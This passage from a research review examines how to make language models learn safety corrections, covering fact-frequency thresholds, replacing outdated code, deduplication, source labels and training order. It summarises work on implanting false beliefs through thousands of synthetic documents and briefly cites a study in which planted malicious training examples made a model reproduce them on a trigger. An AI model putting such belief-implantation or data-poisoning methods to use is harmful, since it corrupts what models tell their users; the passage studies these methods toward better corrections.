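A document can also be so rare that extra training on it achieves nothing. Gu and colleagues studied this with invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and the wording changed each time it appeared. The researchers mixed the biographies with web text, trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Only exact matches counted as correct.

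For a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, the results changed abruptly with the mixing ratio:

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so the model had learned almost nothing at a share of 25% or less. At a 20% share, its score stayed near zero even after the researchers extended training until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, showed a similar jump, from near zero at 30% to about 80% at 40%. The two largest models also showed a threshold, though in much shorter runs with fewer biographies.

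Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most, much as someone packing a small bag takes the items worth most for their size. Suppose that the biographies make up a share $r$ of the corpus and each fact has a frequency $p$ within them. One more unit of capacity spent on these facts lowers the total loss by $rp$. The loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ roughly as $A M^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, so a unit spent there lowers the total by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The facts are therefore worth storing only if

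$$rp > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Below that point, web text is the better use of the next unit, however long training lasts. When $r$ is small, the frequency a fact needs is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. Gu and colleagues predicted that the exponent $\alpha+1$ would be 1.283 and measured 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data.

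Their theory suggests two remedies that make each fact more frequent without enlarging the biographies' share of the training data. One is to train on fewer facts. When all 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the data, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing. When the researchers kept a random quarter of them, it recalled 23.5% of the full set, nearly everything it had seen. Keeping 56% raised this to 39.8%, but at 62.5% each fact's frequency fell back below the threshold, and recall dropped to 1.2%. By the same logic, a developer with limited room might do better to train heavily on the most dangerous flaws than lightly on all of them.

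The other remedy is to add very short versions of the facts. For Wikipedia biographies, the researchers wrote lines containing just a name, a birth date and an occupation. Adding lines amounting to 10% of the original text's length roughly doubled each fact's frequency and quadrupled the model's score. At 30%, the frequency roughly tripled and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Entries in vulnerability databases are already close to this form, since they list a library, the affected releases and the fixed release.

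The invented biographies were new to the models, and nothing in the web text contradicted them. The theory assumes that the two sources share no information. A correction must appear often enough for the model to learn it, and the model must then give it instead of the outdated answer, so these results can't show how much weight a correction needs.

For large models, competition from older answers may be a bigger obstacle than the rarity of corrections. At the 30% share, where the smallest successful run began to learn, each biography made up about one token in a million. If the measured power law held for a model a thousand times larger, that model would need only about three tokens in ten billion. In an 11-trillion-token corpus, the example's 50 corrections make up about 45 tokens in ten billion, well above that threshold. This extrapolates far beyond the small models used to measure the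 power law, but it suggests that a large model could learn a correction from a few dozen documents if no older answer competed with it.

### Overturning what a model has learned

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether restating a claim in many documents can override a model's older answer. They used false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. These came to about 20 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

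The models usually learned the new answer, and they applied it to different tasks. For instance, the model trained on the baking documents could use the new temperature when writing code to control a smart oven, although it had not trained on such code. This is encouraging for advisories, which are mostly prose but need to affect code. The models also mostly kept to the new answer when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, or had another model argue against the answer. The method worked less well for statements that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

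The effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible statements, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents and repeat them without losing much. For one implausible statement, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success well, so a developer could use the same test to estimate which corrections need the most documents.

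One statement takes 20 million tokens, about 950 times fewer than the 19 billion in the budget. A likely reason is that these documents came after pretraining, when the model was no longer seeing most of the text that contradicted them, whereas the formula assumes that both answers compete throughout. For 6,947 flaws, the same recipe would take about 139 billion tokens, plus the web pages. Generating the documents cost $16 or $80 per statement, depending on the model used, so the whole set would cost about $111,000 or $556,000.

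The method still needs many documents in more recent work. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per statement in its main experiments. It also tried 200 to 500 per statement, with the statement supplied in the prompt, and these models abandoned the statement more easily when challenged. The two versions differ in more than document count, so the comparison doesn't establish the minimum number needed.

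Slocum and colleagues found that models trained heavily on a new statement sometimes brought it up in answers to barely related questions. They reduced this by mixing web pages into the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without such measures, a model might warn users about `requests` when they ask about something else.

Whether thousands of corrections can share one model is less clear. In one test, Slocum and colleagues put 40 statements into a smaller model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts one after another in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, the study of "forgotten" facts mentioned earlier. Most of these facts conflicted with common knowledge. When each lesson repeated one statement in two fixed formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions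 about the earlier facts after the last lesson. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%.

Varied examples also helped models use the facts they learned. In one test, models had to say whether a container made of an invented metal that melts when cold would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained on one repeated statement of the fact could often recite it but not draw the conclusion, and training longer on the same statement did not reliably help.

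How long the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught later facts. Teaching the later facts through varied examples instead of repeated statements raised recall of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while changing how they taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. A developer who adds corrections in regular updates would therefore need to write each new batch in varied forms, partly to protect the corrections already in the model.

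## The case for removing or replacing outdated copies

Removing outdated copies raises the corrections' share of the training data without repeating documents or generating new text, and no document takes up an outsized part of a training step. The developer has to find the outdated copies, but for code some of that work is already done, because version histories show which files somebody later fixed.

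Once a pipeline has found an outdated file, it can delete the file or swap in the later version. Deleting lowers $n$, the number of outdated copies. Swapping also raises $m$, the number of corrections, by the same amount. If the pipeline treats a share $f$ of the outdated copies, the formula gives the corrected answer a probability of

$$p_{\text{delete}} = \frac{m}{m+(1-f)n}, \qquad p_{\text{replace}} = \frac{m+fn}{m+n}.$$

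With the earlier example of 50 corrections and a million outdated copies, the difference is enormous:

| Outdated copies treated | Corrected answer if deleted | Corrected answer if replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.006% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99% |

Deleting outdated copies has very little effect until almost all of them are gone. To reach a 95% probability of the corrected answer by deletion alone, the pipeline could leave no more than two of the million copies. The effect of replacement is proportional to the number of copies replaced, and replacement also makes loss weights practical. Replacing a tenth of the copies lowers the weight needed to make the two answers equally likely from 20,000 to 9.

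A replaced file also looks more like the code a model has to write than most advisories do. If a project's owner changes `requests==2.31.0` to a later release, the new dependency file has the corrected version in the same place the old file had the outdated one.

### Finding files that somebody later fixed

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used version histories to look for such files in The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for pretraining language models. They compared it with World of Code, a research archive that covers the histories of nearly all public software projects. The archive holds over 26 billion file versions, about 45 times as many as The Stack v2.

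Each file in The Stack v2 has a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, so identical files have identical hashes. The researchers looked up the hashes in the archive to find commits, the recorded changes in a project's history, that had updated those files. They then searched the programmer's message for each commit. They took words such as "fix", "bug" or "patch" as signs of a probable bug fix, and a CVE number as a sign of a fix for a known vulnerability.

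Matching files by hash works across projects. Suppose one team copied a vulnerable file in 2015 and never touched it again, while another team fixed its own identical copy in 2019. The second team's commit is evidence that both copies are vulnerable, and a search of the first project's history alone would miss it.

Jahanshahi and Mockus ran this on samples of the full collection and of its most heavily deduplicated subset:

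| | Full set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 583 million | 87 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those changed by a probable bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files never changed after their creation | 58% | 53% |

They then searched all of the smaller set for vulnerability fixes and found 19,944 files that had later been changed in a commit mentioning a CVE. The commit messages named 6,947 different CVEs. Many of the newer versions had been available for years when The Stack v2 came out in 2024, since the median commit that updated a file dated from June 2020.

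Replacing the 19,944 files would take little work, since they make up only about one file in 4,400, but it probably wouldn't much change the version numbers a model writes. There are only about three files per CVE, and many are probably the vulnerable library's own source code. The files that teach a model to write `requests==2.31.0` mostly belong to other people's projects, whose owners may never have heard of the flaw. The repaired collection would therefore contain safer copies of the library but mostly the same outdated version pins.

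Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest going further and taking every newer version, whatever its commit message says, because the messages for many fixes don't contain the keywords. That would replace about 9 million files in the smaller set and 101 million in the full one. Some updates would introduce new bugs, but the researchers expect the updates to remove far more than they introduce. The pipeline would also have to repeat the process, since a file's next version may also be outdated.

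Commit messages are only a rough guide to which changes fix bugs. When the researchers checked 20 supposed bug fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. A commit that mentions a CVE may also change a test or release notes along with the flawed code. If maintainers fix a vulnerability without mentioning it, a search of the messages will miss the fix.

The bug-fix percentages, which come from a sample of commits, are also more reliable than totals scaled up from them, because a file changed by many commits can turn up repeatedly. Multiplying the sample of the smaller set by 128, as the paper suggests, would give about 97,000 files with CVE fixes, nearly five times the number in the complete search. But as a share of files with newer versions, the two results are close, at 0.27% and 0.22%.

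The method can't identify an outdated file if nobody ever fixed an identical copy. More than half of the files in each set have no recorded change since their creation. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that this code got little use and recommend favouring files with a longer history, but they didn't test whether the unchanged files are worse.

They also did not train a model on the repaired files, so their results show only that a corpus contains code with known fixes. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models, makes the same distinction between exposure to bad code and its effect. It lists ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output, including one in which researchers planted malicious examples and the model reproduced them when a trigger appeared.

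### Training on filtered code

The larger of two experiments that retrained a model on filtered code supports removal. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took 4.4 million Python functions with written descriptions from the first version of The Stack. They scanned these with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns associated with known mistakes. Most of its rules concern security, and the rest cover areas such as correctness and maintainability. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions.

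The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the whole set. They fine-tuned a second copy after removing the flagged functions and a smaller number with syntax errors. Each model then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's, and both models were about equally good at writing code that worked.

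The first model produced flagged code at close to the rate in its training data, roughly as frequency matching predicts. The second model's fine-tuning data contained no flagged code, so the remaining 2.16% may come from its pretraining on two trillion tokens. Removing the functions with syntax errors made much less difference, cutting such errors from 7.13% of the output to 6.68%. Perhaps these errors are mostly the model's own mistakes, not patterns copied from the data, in which case cleaning the data would do little to reduce them.

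Since Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to filter the data and to judge the output, the second model may have learned to avoid only the vulnerabilities Semgrep can detect. But they describe earlier work by Cotroneo and colleagues that varied the proportion of vulnerable functions in training sets of under 700. Models trained on more vulnerable functions wrote more vulnerable code.

The other experiment is much weaker. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) used Bandit, a scanner for security problems in Python, to filter 113,811 functions down to 106,846. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an older code model whose size they don't give, for five passes on the original and filtered sets separately, then tested both versions on only five requests.

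Most of the output was useless. When asked to encrypt a string, both models repeated the same input checks dozens of times and never encrypted anything. The models differed in security only when asked to look up a user in a database. The model trained on unfiltered code put the user name straight into the query, which could let an attacker insert database commands. The model trained on filtered code used placeholders, which prevent this, although its query also needed repairs before it would run. Xia and Alalfi say their evidence that filtering makes output more secure is weak.

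Both experiments started from models that had already learned from unfiltered code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, favours filtering during pretraining because insecure habits are hard to undo later. No one seems to have published a test of this by pretraining a large model with and without the flagged code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (May 2026) still offered filtering with scanners as a suggestion to model developers.

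### Removing hacking data from a leading model

The closest thing to such a test on a large recent model concerns the ability to attack software. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this is its earlier model Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights and wanted to limit misuse.

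Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting vulnerabilities as this later training grew. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in mid-training, a stage that continues pretraining on a more selective mix, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

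It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released version on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

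Removal doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on skills a model also learns from ordinary programming, such as following how data moves through a program. The starting model had also gone through K3's pretraining, which Moonshot did not redo.

Removing the files that contain the target should have a larger effect when the target is an outdated version number, because general programming skill is unlikely to lead a model to choose requests 2.31.0 over the library's other releases. The Kimi result is more relevant to insecure coding habits, which a model can learn from many sources that no filter would flag.

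Filtering training data to prevent misuse could also remove corrections. A filter that excludes all security-related text would remove the advisories, exploit write-ups and patches that explain why the old code is unsafe.

### Flaws that filters miss

Version numbers and deprecated functions are among the easier things to filter, because a program can search for the exact name and check it against a public database. The pipeline could also substitute the new name automatically, but the surrounding code may depend on the old behaviour. For instance, `torch.linalg.svd` returns one of its three results in a different form from `torch.svd`, so changing only the name can produce a program that runs but gives wrong answers.

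Most of the vulnerable versions in PinTrace had no CVE-free release in the same major series. Deleting every file with a vulnerable pin would therefore remove nearly every pin from those series, including pins to the safest version available.

Faulty logic is much harder to find. A scanner like Semgrep looks for suspicious patterns, but a program can be unsafe because a check is missing, and that check might legitimately be in another function or file. Akhoundali and colleagues had to attack the copied Node.js file servers to confirm that they were exploitable. Missed files matter a lot under the formula, since a scanner that deletes nine in ten outdated copies still leaves the corrected answer at 0.05%. False alarms affect the result less, but each one removes a good file.

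Filtering out unsafe code may leave few examples of some tasks. C programs often calculate how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by their size. If the product is too large for the computer's number format, it wraps around to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it. Blain and Noiseux say that C code online overwhelmingly lacks a check for this, and suggest that models have learned the unchecked version as correct. In their tests, an explicit instruction to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on memory-allocation tasks. Removing the unchecked code would remove most examples of this task, so a developer would need to add the missing checks or write new examples.

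### When deduplication keeps the wrong copy

Exact deduplication, which removes extra copies of identical files, safely reduces the number of outdated copies. A fix always changes a file's contents, so deduplication never removes the fixed file as a duplicate of the old one. But it does little about pinned versions, because a million dependency files can share the line `requests==2.31.0` and differ in everything else.

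Removing nearly identical files is riskier because a security fix is often tiny. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. To fix CVE-2019-12111, the maintainers of the networking program MiniUPnP added the condition `src != NULL` to a function that copies an address, so that it skips the copy when there is no address.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare the short sequences of words in two files. Suppose a file contains 1,000 words and symbols, and a fix like this one adds four in a single place. If no sequence repeats, the two versions share 992 of the 1,004 different five-word sequences found in either, or about 99%. Almost any near-duplicate threshold would put the two versions in the same group, and the pipeline would keep only one.

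If deduplication keeps a random file from a group with 20 old copies and one fixed copy, it discards the fix 95% of the time. If it keeps the oldest file, it always discards the fix. A better rule is to use version histories to keep the latest version in each group, so the matching that Jahanshahi and Mockus did would be most useful just before deduplication.

It is unclear how often deduplication keeps an outdated copy in practice. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus did not check which file deduplication had kept from each group. The smaller, deduplicated set has proportionally fewer files with newer versions than the full set. This might mean that deduplication favours current code, but the two percentages partly describe different files, because only 26% of the smaller set also appears in the full set, which should contain all of it.

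### Old code that a model still needs

A model might need examples of vulnerable code to recognise it, but those examples are not enough on their own. Damie and colleagues showed 14 models versions of a function from before and after a security fix and asked which they preferred, without mentioning security. On 500 C and C++ functions, GLM-5 chose the fixed version 88% of the time and GPT-5.4 87%, but Mistral Large 2512 chose it only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to pick the more secure version raised the average by only two percentage points, and Codestral 2508 did worse with that instruction.

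These models had presumably all trained on plenty of flawed public code, so something else must explain the differences between them. The test can't show how a model without any flawed examples would do, because the researchers didn't vary the training data. A careful developer could keep the flawed version next to its fix, so that the model learns from the comparison, instead of leaving it in the corpus as ordinary code to imitate.

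Maintenance is a stronger reason to keep some old code. Banks, hospitals and factories run software that depends on old libraries, and a model that had never seen `torch.svd` would be less useful to someone replacing it. Some projects, such as the Java 7 project in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, also can't use the newest release. Moonshot made a related argument for releasing its model, saying that open weights help organisations secure "older systems that receive little attention" (quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026).

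Developers can replace most of the old code and keep some. Replacing 99% of a million outdated copies would leave 10,000, and the extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' results suggested that a large model might learn a fact from a few dozen documents. If that is even roughly right, the model could still read and repair the old code while giving the corrected answer by default. This compromise is much harder with deletion, because the 10,000 remaining copies would still outnumber the 50 corrections by 200 to one.

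## The case for labelling documents by source

Starting every training document with a label that names its source would let a developer keep all one million outdated copies. The frequency formula compares answers that follow the same context, and a label changes the context. `requests==` in a maintainer's file and `requests==` in an old forum answer would therefore become two contexts with separate counts. As long as the label is present, the million old copies are not counted against the 50 corrections.

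This technique, metadata conditioning, takes little extra work because web crawls already record each page's address. The developer doesn't have to find the outdated files or generate new text, and someone who maintains an old system can still get the old answer. If vendors' advisories keep turning out right and old forum answers often don't, the model might also learn to rely more on advisories in general, including a new one that it has seen only a few times.

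That last possibility is the most attractive part of the case, but it requires separate evidence, because a label may let a prompt select one of several answers without making the model give any source more weight.

### Web addresses in pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's web domain, such as `en.wikipedia.org`, before its text for the first 90% of training. The model read the domain but was not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training used text without domains, so that the model would also work when users don't supply one. This phase was necessary because a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no domains, against 55.7% for a model trained on ordinary text throughout.

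With the unlabelled phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well. Labels improved the average at all four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

They also varied what the label contained:

| Label in the first 90% of training | Average score |
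|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain (`en.wikipedia.org`) | 56.7% |
| Full address of the page | 56.8% |
| Ending only (`org`) | 56.2% |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6% |

A random string contains no hint that Wikipedia is more carefully written than a message board, so the benefit can't depend on what the addresses mean. The label seems mainly to group documents that belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why this helps. The model could still learn from the text that one group is more useful than another, or grouping could help it organise what it learns without any judgement of quality.

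After training, adding a real web address to the prompt can change how well the model performs. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 60.9% with that of a trivia site. This supports the more modest claim that a label can select among things the model has learned.

### Which labels help

Scrambled addresses work as labels, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that explicit quality scores did not. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With full addresses as labels, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training. Quality scores and broad topic labels gave no such speed-up, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit.

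The gain from addresses also appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model averaged 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit of the 90/10 schedule, perhaps because they used different data and test software. They got their gains by leaving a random tenth of the text unlabelled throughout training.

Quality scores may have failed because they were too coarse, with only three possible values. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) made the scale at least ten times finer in *Beyond URLs*, the average with five examples rose from 46.6% to 47.3%, compared with 47.7% for addresses. Using fine scores and addresses together gave no further gain by the end of training. A "trusted" or "untrusted" mark would be coarser than any of these, although the scores measured how educational a page was rather than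 whether its claims were correct.

Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars. Each grammar resulted from five choices between two sets of rules, which makes 32 combinations. Half of the training strings came with a label that revealed some or all of the choices. The models then had to complete new strings grammatically without any label:

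| Choices revealed by the label in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels hadn't learned to work out the grammar from a few symbols. Longer prompts gave them enough evidence to recover, and some then did better than the model trained without labels.

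A request to complete `requests==` can be as uninformative as a five-symbol prompt. The artificial grammars probably exaggerate the collapse, since Fan and colleagues saw no loss on short prompts with real text. But a developer who adds detailed labels should test the model on short, unlabelled prompts before relying on it.

*Beyond URLs* also tried placing the label after the text and training the model to predict it. This gives the model practice at recognising a document's source or quality from its contents, which is roughly what the grammar models lacked. Coarse quality scores raised the average to 47.1% when placed at the end of a document, but didn't help at the start. Addresses worked better at the start than at the end.

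Some developers already label their data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

### Labelling the requests advisory

A domain label would work badly for the requests advisory. GitHub hosts the advisory, but it also hosts a huge number of repositories that still pin 2.31.0, and `github.com` would put them all in one group. The label has to be more specific, for example:

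```
PUBLISHER: maintainers of requests
TYPE: security advisory

Releases of requests before 2.32.0 can skip
certificate checks. Use 2.32.0 or later.
```

The label would list a different publisher and document type for an old forum answer than for a safety advisory. It could also include a date, which would help separate the advisory from later ones.

What happens if the user's request has no label? *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple model. Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ the next token and $f$ the source. A model without a label has to average over the sources that the text might come from:

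$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\,p(f \mid c).$$

Suppose that all 50 corrections come from maintainers, that all million outdated copies come from elsewhere, and that each correction contains the string `requests==` followed by the new version. The corrected answer then has a probability of 100% under the maintainers' label and zero under any other. Without a label, the model's prediction depends on `requests==` alone, and only 50 of the 1,000,050 occurrences of that string come from maintainers. The corrected answer therefore has a probability of 0.005%, the same as before anyone added labels.

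A final training phase without labels doesn't change this if it uses the same mixture of documents. The results of the grammar experiments match the calculation in one respect. Labels lowered the model's average prediction loss when they were also present during use, and made no significant difference when they were absent.

The obvious remedy is to put the label before every request. A company that runs a coding assistant can add these few tokens without involving the user. Some of the training documents with the maintainers' label should be ordinary programs and dependency files that use the corrected release. If only advisories carry the label, the assistant may start writing advisories when someone wants code.

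*Steerable by Design* describes another option, in which the model itself predicts the label and receives it through a separate input that ordinary text can't change. But given an old-looking dependency file, a model that predicts the source accurately would predict the label for ordinary repositories and then write the old version.

The best evidence on labels and competing facts in real text comes from geography. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with and without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. The test counted a success if changing the country in the prompt shifted the model's scores towards the right answer in both cases:

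| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both columns come from prompts that included the country and continent. Most of the successes at 3 billion parameters therefore needed only a label in the prompt, and training with labels added less than three percentage points. Without a location in the prompt, no model could succeed, because the two questions were identical.

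In a separate test of how well the models predicted news text, the web address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full label. Labels could not make up for leaving a whole continent out of the training data, so they would not help with an advisory published after the knowledge cutoff. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest testing dates and source types in the same way. Those tests would be closer to safety corrections, where the outdated answer is wrong everywhere.

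### Source names and junk data

Labels may also help a model use its limited capacity on useful documents. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with invented biographies. The useful biographies made up an eighth of the training tokens, and each person in them appeared 100 times. The rest of the tokens were junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in the training data.

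The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put the same special token before every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. With the token and 300 appearances per person, the models stored as much as they had from 100 appearances with no junk. The models learned during training, without being told what the token meant, that text after it was worth storing.

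This is the strongest result in favour of labels, but the facts in the useful biographies recurred more often than those in the junk. Neither set was more truthful, and the junk never contradicted the useful facts. Training could therefore give this sort of priority to a source that repeats the same mistake often enough.

Outdated pins also resemble another condition in the same experiment, in which the junk consisted of only 1,000 people's biographies, repeated many times. That junk did no damage, even though the useful biographies had no token. A million copies of `requests==2.31.0` likewise take up very little of a model's capacity. They cause trouble because they conflict with the corrections, and the experiment included no conflicting data.

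### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

No published study appears to have tested source labels on conflicting safety facts. The nearest experiments use invented names and invented chatbots.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) took a set of about 4,000 famous people and gave many of them aliases made of random characters. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

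In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, so the answers about xyz described a queen. Definitions with the other tag never matched, so the answers about an alias defined as Socrates might describe someone who had lived in Britain.

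The second stage contained only new definitions, all of them correct. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases without showing any tag. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag.

The tags were random strings and the new definitions were equally true, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model also predicted the text of all the definitions about equally well during training, but it used some more than others afterwards. The case for labels relies on this behaviour, which doesn't require a label to be present when the model is used.

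The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. In that test, though, definitions with the new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one, in which case labelling known bad sources could matter more than labelling advisories. When the model trained on both sets of data together, which is closer to pretraining, definitions with the reliable tag did better than those with the new tag.

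Several other variations bear on how a developer might label corrections:

- **Imperfect sources.** When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. At 95% reliability, it relied more on the tag than on whether a definition matched the answers. It even absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag.
- **Word order.** The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. An advisory may therefore teach more if it names the library first and the safe release afterwards.
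- **Model size.** The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with size.
- **Batch size.** Larger batches, meaning more examples per training step, weakened the effect and also made the model worse at the whole task.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that, after the first stage, weight updates from definitions with the reliable tag pointed in a direction closer to that of updates from the matching questions, so learning the definition also helped with the answers. They measured this difference but don't know what causes it. They also couldn't tell from the model's internal activity while it answered which tag an alias's definition had carried. The tag seems to affect how the model learns a statement, and the model may keep no usable record of where the statement came from.

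In that experiment, the new definitions didn't contradict each other. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a test in which two sources disagreed directly. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For each chatbot, a source called TechNews described one task and BusinessNews another. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source named. These matched one of the two sources and so revealed which had been right. For the other 20, the model had only the two conflicting descriptions:

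| How often TechNews was right about the 40 | Model gave TechNews's answer for the other 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When sources disagreed, the model nearly always sided with the one that was right three times in four. But this only required it to recall that source's description of a chatbot. When the researchers asked it to behave like the chatbot described, early results were inconclusive. Similarly, a coding model might state that release 2.31.0 is unsafe but still use it in the code it writes.

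Later work has added more interpretation than new tests. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both results as a model inferring a hidden cause, in this case a source's reliability, from scattered training examples.

Other findings suggest that models don't reliably make this inference from ordinary cues. Slocum and colleagues asked Llama to rate the synthetic documents used to teach it false claims. It rated many as highly likely to be machine-written, yet adopted the claims when trained on them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that recent models struggled to judge sources even when the prompt included the sources' addresses. Its researchers expect capable models trained with source labels to do better.

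A more fundamental problem with applying learned trust to corrections is that both tagging experiments treated a source as reliable when it agreed with the rest of the training text. The requests advisory contradicts a million dependency files. If only advisories carry a label, the model may learn that labelled text is a poor guide to what other code contains.

A broader label that covers everything maintainers publish should work better. Maintainers also publish manuals, and most public code uses the function names and arguments in those manuals. From this agreement, the model could learn to trust text with the label, including advisories. The result at 95% reliability gives some support for this, because the model favoured text with the trusted tag even when other training text contradicted it. However, there were at most six contradicting questions and answers per person.

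## The case for training on newer documents last

A document's date is much easier to establish than its reliability, and for corrections it may be nearly as useful. An advisory comes out after the code it warns about, and any advisory that replaces it is newer still. A developer could therefore sort the training text by date and train on the newest part last, without having to find the corrections, search for outdated copies or decide which publishers to trust. The same method works for medicine and software.

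There is fairly good evidence that text used late in training influences the finished model more than earlier text does. It is less clear that newer documents mostly contain newer advice.

### Putting the year before the text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) made early use of dates as labels in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They trained a 737-million-parameter model on news from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage, and trained another model on the same news without the prefix. Both models then filled gaps in sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", and the researchers scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with that of the correct answer.

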